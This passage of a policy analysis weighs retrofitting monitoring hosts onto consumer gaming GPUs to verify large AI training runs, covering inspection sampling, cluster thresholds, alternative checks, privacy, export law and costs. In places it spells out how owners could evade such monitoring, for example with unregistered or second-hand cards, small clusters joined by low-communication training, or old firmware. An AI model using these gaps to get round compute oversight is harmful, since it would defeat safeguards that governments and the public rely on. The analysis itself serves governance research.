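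Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners send them to a central site. His data-centre example would then need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Visits to private homes would be slower. If each inspector made 400 visits a year, 306,000 inspections would take about 765 people, a large staff by arms-control standards but smaller than that of many tax offices. The average card would be inspected about once in 330 years.

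### Why the small sample is misleading

All these numbers assume that every card is on the register, has a working mated host and is available when the inspector asks for it. An owner who trains only on unregistered cards will never appear in the sample, however many inspections the Verifier makes.

Near-complete registration wouldn't be enough. If the Verifier missed one card in a thousand, 100,000 cards would stay off the register, and by the earlier assumption about 10,000 of them would be fast. By the estimates in the section on training, that is enough for four 90-day runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same time. Even one such run would need at least 2,100 fast cards, so the Verifier would have to register 99.98 per cent of all fast cards to leave too few. One owner would still have to gather the missing cards, and most would belong to people with no interest in training a model. But that owner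 could look for them on the second-hand market, where their prices would probably rise once registration began.

At the $500 to $1,300 a card estimated earlier, retrofitting 100 million cards would cost $50 billion to $130 billion. If each card took an hour, the work would occupy about 55,000 technicians for a year. Meanwhile, manufacturers would ship another 47 million cards. They could fit hosts to those more cheaply at the factory, and after some years factory-fitted cards would outnumber retrofitted ones. But an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep using an old card without a host.

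Inspectors would also struggle to reach owners. If 5 per cent of those chosen each year couldn't produce the card because they had moved, sold it or thrown it away, 153,000 inspections would leave about 7,600 unexplained cases a year. Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which is fair for a company that has agreed to inspections and keeps an inventory, but would be unfair to somebody who had given away an old computer.

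He also notes that several Provers could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that auditing any one of them would reveal little. He proposes treating them all as one large Prover and sampling from the whole world's chips. This would be the normal case for gaming cards, since most owners have only one. A country that monitored its own cards thoroughly could still miss a run that also used cards in other countries.

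### Every card, or only cards in clusters?

The other option is to fit hosts only where somebody has gathered many cards together. If a million cards were in such places (a guess), fitting them would cost $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion, about a hundredth as much as fitting all cards. As the table shows, inspections would also fall about a hundredfold, and one visit could cover many cards.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours an even narrower approach. It suggests that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs from flexHEG monitoring, because recalling existing cards would be impractical and anyone who stockpiled them would be conspicuous. That seems right for a stockpile large enough to compete with leading AI companies, but it is less convincing at 10²⁴ FLOP, where a few thousand cards might be enough.

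Besides the 10²⁴ FLOP limit mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a threshold for clusters. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if connections of more than 25 gigabits a second link their machines, or if they work together on the same task.

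Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses, chosen to avoid affecting ordinary people. Individuals very rarely own more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second. Gaming cards reach the threshold for much less money. It takes 41 RTX 5090s to reach it by memory, which would have cost about $82,000 at the launch price, and 76 to reach it by computing speed. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, probably because they count a faster but less precise kind of 16-bit arithmetic. By that ratio, 49 cards would cross the threshold for speed.

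The number of cards covered also depends on which memory counts. Rahman recommends the same limit of 1,280 gigabytes, but counts only high-bandwidth memory, the kind in data-centre chips. He points out that this would exempt render farms, whose cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. Scher and colleagues write "accelerator memory", which seems to include both. An animation studio with 50 RTX 5090s would therefore have to register under their wording but not under Rahman's.

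Either version would need changes before it suited gaming cards. Under a literal reading, 41 gamers with RTX 5090s in the same block of flats would form a covered cluster because their cards are in one building. A better rule would depend on whether one person or organisation controls the cards. The part about chips that work together is more useful because it would legally cover home computers training one model together, although it wouldn't help anyone find them.

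A group just below the threshold, with 40 RTX 5090s at 30 per cent utilisation, would take about 13 years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP alone. But Rahman finds that several groups below the threshold can together exceed it by using low-communication training. A lower threshold would make this approach more expensive, but it would also cover more small businesses, university laboratories and gaming cafés.

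Fitting hosts only in clusters would also leave the Verifier with no direct evidence about cards outside them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests an indirect check. If every publicly available model matched a verified training run, observers could infer that nobody had released a model from an unverified run. This would work well against the internet swarms described earlier, since most of them want publicity, but it wouldn't reveal a model that its owner kept secret.

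### What could replace the retrofit?

Shavit's own alternatives are finding data centres and regulating network switches. Baker and colleagues describe six other "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Only one of the six, security features built into AI chips, requires a change to the chip. The other five use network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

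The comparison below is an engineering analysis. It assumes a working retrofit on registered cards.

| Measure | What it could catch that a retrofit would miss | What a retrofit could catch that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Halls full of unregistered cards | Forbidden training in a hall with a legitimate purpose, or in homes |
| Regulating switches | Somebody building a fast cluster, before training starts | Training over ordinary connections |
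| Network taps | Data from unregistered chips in the same cluster | Work on a single card that sends little data |
| Power sensors | Computing by any chip in the building | Which model the cards were training |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden cards, false records and future plans | Training by a small, loyal group |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret purchases, and sites that refuse inspectors | Activity too small or ordinary to attract attention |

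Searching for data centres works best when the sites are very large. Rahman argues that nobody can hide a data centre big enough for frontier training, because satellites and power-grid records would reveal it. A hall of 21,000 RTX 5090s would draw about 12 megawatts, which should be noticeable, but 2,100 cards would draw only 1.2 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. They argue that distributed training lets many sites act as one, and that chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. The supply chain for gaming cards is narrow at the factory but then spreads through thousands of shops.

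Regulating switches would exploit gaming cards' lack of fast links. An owner who wants to train on these cards in the conventional way has to buy network equipment that few households need, so a sales register for that equipment would cover far fewer buyers than a register of cards. Scher and Thiergart describe a related control for sites that inspectors can visit. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but send very little outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough for a finished model's answers but too slow for the updates that training requires.

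Low-communication training weakens both ideas because it needs neither fast switches nor much outside bandwidth. Rahman rejects the obvious extension of limiting everyone's internet connection. He rates the burden on the public as "extreme" and the effect on a state as low. He also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since encryption hides its contents and the volume can look like ordinary household use.

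Taps and power sensors are closer alternatives to the retrofit, at least in a cluster. Baker and colleagues think installers could add both to existing hardware. One meter and a few taps could cover a room of cards, whereas the retrofit needs a host for each card. Taps and power sensors both still have unsolved technical problems, and the sensors probably also need a separate trusted cluster to repeat some of the work. Neither could cover millions of homes at reasonable cost.

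Whistleblower programmes need no equipment, so a government could start one now. Baker and colleagues warn that the effectiveness of these programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Rahman thinks distributed training is especially vulnerable to whistleblowers, because installing and maintaining machines at hundreds of sites takes a large workforce. His model is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. A swarm that recruits the public is even more exposed. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, so an inspector presumably could have too.

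Investigators could also look for large purchases. At the launch price, 21,000 RTX 5090s would cost about $42 million, and an order of that size should attract attention. The 2,100 cards for a smaller run would cost about $4.2 million, which a buyer could more easily explain as ordinary business. Rahman adds challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia made 18 such visits a year to each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. That is far fewer than 153,000, but intelligence helped choose the sites, whereas a random sample of gaming cards would consist almost entirely of cards used for games.

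For a known cluster, the retrofit therefore has to justify its cost against that of a few shared meters and taps. Its advantage is the memory snapshot, which could tie a particular card to a particular model. In homes, no other measure in the table would produce a technical record of what each card did, but the Verifier would also find registration and fitting most difficult there. A government worried about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably do better to first register clusters, reward informants and investigate large purchases, and then offer the retrofit to owners of registered clusters who would accept it in return for keeping their cards in use.

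## Who could require the retrofit, and on what terms?

Shavit himself raises the main ethical objection. He writes that enforcing rules against every harmful use of AI at the hardware level would mean surveilling and policing people's use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He was writing about small models and the misuse of finished ones, not the retrofit, but his objection also applies to the retrofit because a host on every gaming card would have to log small uses to find large ones.

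Shavit argues that his framework limits the danger from authoritarian governments because it can't stop people from training small models. The retrofit would weaken that protection because it would extend logging to the machines people use to train small models.

### What each kind of record would reveal

A home computer's graphics memory usually contains the images of open windows, so a full copy could include a bank statement or a frame from a video call. If the owner runs a chatbot on the card, a copy could also reveal recent conversations. Even a copy of only the model's weights can reveal private information, because a model fine-tuned on somebody's emails may be able to reproduce parts of them.

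Shavit's Verifier normally gets a hash rather than the full copy, but an authority could still use the hash to test a guess. To find out who was running a particular public model, for example, it could lay out that model's weights as the card does, compute the hash and look for a match. This might work if the hash covered only the weights, but not if it covered the entire memory, because one different pixel would change the result. The host could prevent such matching by mixing a secret random number into each hash and disclosing the number only at an inspection.

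That protection ends when an inspector asks for the copy that was hashed. Since Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, the owner's privacy then depends on the rules for when inspectors may ask and what they may examine.

Activity counters contain none of the owner's data, but readings taken every second would show when somebody came home, how long they played and whether they were awake at 3 a.m. A US federal appeals court considered a similar record in 2018, after residents of Naperville, Illinois, objected to electricity meters that recorded household use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the data was a search under the Constitution. It found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't trying to catch criminals, but added that shorter intervals could change its conclusion. The GPU readings would be 900 times as frequent, and their purpose would be to catch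 people breaking a rule.

Counters are therefore less intrusive than an occasional hash only if the host summarises them. The table gives an engineering analysis of the options.

| Record | What an authority could learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of memory | Documents on the screen, chatbot conversations, the model itself | Leave it with the owner, and examine only the weights, in a trusted cluster |
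| Hash of the weights | When the card was on, and whether it held a model the authority already has | Mix in a secret random number |
| Counters read every second | When somebody used the card, and probably for what kind of work | Keep the readings on the host and delete them after a fixed period |
| Weekly total | Roughly how long the card appeared to be training | Report it only above a threshold |

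### The argument over a narrow duty

A government could avoid most of these problems by requiring hosts only in large clusters, keeping the logs on the hosts, and making inspectors show cause before reading the logs. Few people keep dozens of high-end cards at home, so the duty would fall mainly on businesses and universities, which can keep personal files on other computers. Storing logs locally would leave no central database to steal or search. In the United States, officials usually need a warrant or consent to inspect a home, but courts allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses.

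However, the requirement to show cause conflicts with Shavit's sampling method. His detection probabilities depend on random inspections, and an inspector who needs a specific suspicion would never visit most clusters. A workable compromise might be to make random inspection a condition of running a registered cluster and to require a warrant everywhere else.

Opponents would still have good reason to fear that the duty would expand. With different software, a host that can recognise training could look for pirated games or banned chatbots. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced software that would compare hashes of photos on iPhones with hashes of known child abuse images. Security researchers warned that governments would press Apple to search for other material. Apple promised to refuse, but abandoned the plan the following year. If the Verifier published the code, attestation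 would let the owner of a mated host check which software it was running, but it wouldn't stop a later government from approving different software.

The host would also be a security risk, because it would have access to the card's data and the owner couldn't remove it. A single flaw could expose every monitored computer, and a faulty update could disable them all. The US government tried something similar in 1993, when it promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let agencies with legal authority recover the keys. The next year the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users avoid the key-recovery feature, and the project soon collapsed. More recently, criminals misused a trusted anti-cheat driver from the game *Genshin Impact* to turn off antivirus software.

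The Verifier would approve the host's programs and NVIDIA would sign the card's firmware, so the owner, or a foreign government, would also have to trust both of them. Shavit suggests using open-source roots of trust, whose designs outsiders can check for hidden weaknesses, and notes that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. An open design would help, but someone would still have to hold the signing keys.

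These objections seem strong enough to rule out requiring a host CPU in every home. They are weaker for a registered data center, because its operator knows the terms in advance and can buy different hardware.

### What owners have accepted before

People have argued for decades about chips that report on the computers they are in. In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors.

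Microsoft announced a more ambitious system, Palladium, in 2002. It would have given PCs a protected area and a way to attest to the software running there. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called this kind of technology "treacherous computing" because outside companies could use it to decide which programs people ran. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let owners make their computers give a false attestation. That would protect owners from control by software companies, but it would make a mated host useless to the Verifier, which needs evidence that the owner can't falsify. Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had planned.

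The security chip at the centre of the dispute, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), became common anyway. Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. Some competitive games now check for a TPM or for Secure Boot, the feature that blocks unapproved startup software. *Battlefield 6* (2025) requires Secure Boot on PCs, and its publisher, Electronic Arts, reported selling more than seven million copies in three days, including console copies. The sales show that players tolerate such checks, though they may dislike them. But players benefit when a game has less cheating, and anyone who objects to the checks can play something else.

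Protected video involves a similar exchange. Streaming services send their highest-quality video only to devices with approved security features, and most viewers never notice. The arrangement can fail when a manufacturer drops a required feature. Playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC required Intel's SGX security feature, which Intel removed from its newer consumer processors, so a new PC might not play discs its owner already had.

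Owners have been much less tolerant of hidden or unavoidable controls. In 2005 Sony BMG had to recall music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software and left computers open to attack. In 2023 Google proposed a way for websites to require proof that a visitor's browser and device were unmodified, but dropped it within months, after web developers objected.

If the retrofit were compulsory, an ordinary gamer would get nothing in return, while an animation studio with a large cluster would at least get to keep its cards.

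### Which gaming cards do export rules cover?

The United States already regulates the most powerful gaming cards, but only when they leave the country. Under thresholds that the Commerce Department set in October 2023, a chip falls into the main export category, 3A090, if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. For the cards discussed here, that figure is

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillion operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

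By NVIDIA's specifications, the RTX 4090 does about 330 trillion operations a second in its fastest 16-bit mode, which gives it a score of about 5,300. The RTX 5090 does about 419 trillion, for a score of about 6,700. Chips that score below 4,800 are outside the category if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. NVIDIA therefore made slightly slower versions for China, the RTX 4090 D and the RTX 5090 D.

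These rules control where a card goes, but not what its owner computes with it. Ansari observes that export controls are based on the assumption that authorities can check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. Smuggling suggests this gap is real. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs through regional trade routes. The GPUs included A100s, H100s and cards from the AD102 series, the chip design in the RTX 4090 and some professional cards.

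### The Chip Security Act

Of the pending American bills, the Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring the retrofit. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It still wasn't law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had just agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act's prospects looked good.

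The act defines the products it covers by export category. The Senate text, published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, and the House text, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), both list 3A090 and three related categories. By the arithmetic above, both definitions would include the RTX 4090 and 5090, though neither names any card. A draft substitute from July 2025, published by the House Rules Committee, would have let the Commerce Secretary narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. If the final version contains a similar provision, gaming cards sold abroad could be exempt.

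The lawmakers don't seem to be targeting gaming. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying of a separate export bill that he should have "absolutely no business" interfering with the chips' sale if they were only for war games on an Xbox. But his June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), starts from the same export categories and adds functionally equivalent products, subject to exceptions.

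The act's main requirement concerns location. The version that the committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to help verify whether somebody had illegally diverted the product to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical device or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Companies would have to report tampering, and the department could choose to keep a record of each product's location and user.

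*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) directs the Commerce Secretary to start assessing stronger mechanisms, which might be required later, on the day of enactment. Rehman estimates that the deadlines would let the department wait about four years before requiring any of them, or until late 2030 if the act passes in December 2026. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knew one was coming could move the chips first. Shavit's sampling method depends on avoiding this weakness.

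A permanently attached host CPU would fit the act's broad definition of a mechanism, but the provisions Rehman quotes don't require any record of what a chip computed. Searches found no enacted or pending rule that requires logging of AI training on consumer chips. According to Ansari, existing American, European and British policies on training compute have relied on developers' self-reported figures. The nearest enacted measure is a Commerce Department rule that restricts Chinese firms' remote access to chips but doesn't require a logger on them. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Eastland describes it as a first step toward blocking those firms from clusters that could train advanced models.

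### NVIDIA, its customers and China

Even tracking the location of chips has caused an international dispute. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a data-centre chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in.

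Days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a hidden control built into a chip would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as lost-phone tracking. By that standard, NVIDIA could support a host that owners chose to fit, but would probably oppose one they couldn't remove.

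Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described earlier, was optional at launch. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that customers install. The program can't change the machine's settings, and customers can inspect a sample of the data it collects. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

NVIDIA and its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, were less encouraging about compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company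 could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't confirm his account.

In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly made Fleet Intelligence a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, it announced that it would require the service for all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

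So a monitoring tool went from optional to compulsory for some customers within about a year, without a new law. This shows that a chip company can impose monitoring by contract when customers badly want its chips, and it supports the fear that voluntary monitoring tends to expand. NVIDIA has less influence over people who have already bought a gaming card in a shop, although they depend on it for driver updates.

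China's reaction poses a problem for an international version of the retrofit. Shavit hopes that verification would let chipmakers resume sales in markets that governments have closed to them, but the H20 dispute suggests that a buyer's government might reject the chips because they can be monitored. That government would probably also reject a host that only American authorities could approve, but it would be more likely to accept one whose design and software both sides could examine.

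### New cards, firmware and cards already sold

A government would need different powers for each way of adding monitoring. Requiring changes to new cards is legally the easiest. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are American companies, so Congress could require an identity key or a built-in host in the cards they make. Other governments could make the same features a condition of sale in their markets. The Chip Security Act relies on the power to control exports, so it could apply to an RTX 5090 shipped to Germany but not to one sold in Texas.

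New firmware for existing cards requires the manufacturer's help and the owner's cooperation. A law could order NVIDIA to write the firmware, and new drivers or games could require it. Sony applied similar pressure in 2010, when PlayStation 3 owners lost online play if they refused an update that removed the option to install another operating system. Some of them sued, and Sony eventually settled. But an owner who wanted a card only for training could keep the old firmware and do without new games.

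Recalling cards to fit hosts would require power over millions of individual owners. When Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in 2016, owners had unusually strong reasons to return it. The phones could catch fire, Samsung offered refunds, and software updates stopped many of them from charging. About 96 per cent came back. If the owners of 100 million graphics cards responded at the same rate, four million cards would still lack hosts. By the earlier estimate, a Verifier would have to register 99.98 per cent of fast cards to leave too few unregistered for one large training run.

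American owners might also claim compensation. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of a landlord whom New York had forced to accept a cable company's equipment on her building. The court held that a permanent physical occupation of property requires compensation, however small the equipment, but also recognised that governments can make landlords install and own things such as smoke detectors. An owner's claim therefore looks stronger if the host is a sealed box belonging to the government than if the owner buys and keeps it. This is an inference from the case, and no court seems to have considered a mated host.

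### Who would pay?

Under Shavit's framework, the Prover pays for compliance and the Verifier pays for enforcement. Owners would therefore pay for the retrofit, at an estimated $500 to $1,300 a card, or 25 to 65 per cent of an RTX 5090's launch price. A studio with 50 cards would pay $25,000 to $65,000, plus about $24 a year per card to store the memory copies. It would probably also lose money on resale, because the next buyer would have to accept the attached host.

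Shavit warns that very strict verification can make parties less likely to comply, and he suggests exempting some chips used for education and small-scale research because the burden would be too great. Rather than pay for host CPUs, a university laboratory with an old cluster might throw it away or, worse, sell the cards to someone who wouldn't register them.

Public money would reduce that risk. A government could pay for the hosts by temporarily raising an income-based levy, as Australia did to finance its 1996 gun buyback. It could also put a charge on new graphics cards. At current sales of about 47 million cards a year, a charge of $11 to $28 per card for one year would raise enough to fit hosts to a million cards in clusters, and nearly all of the money would come from people who will never train a large model.
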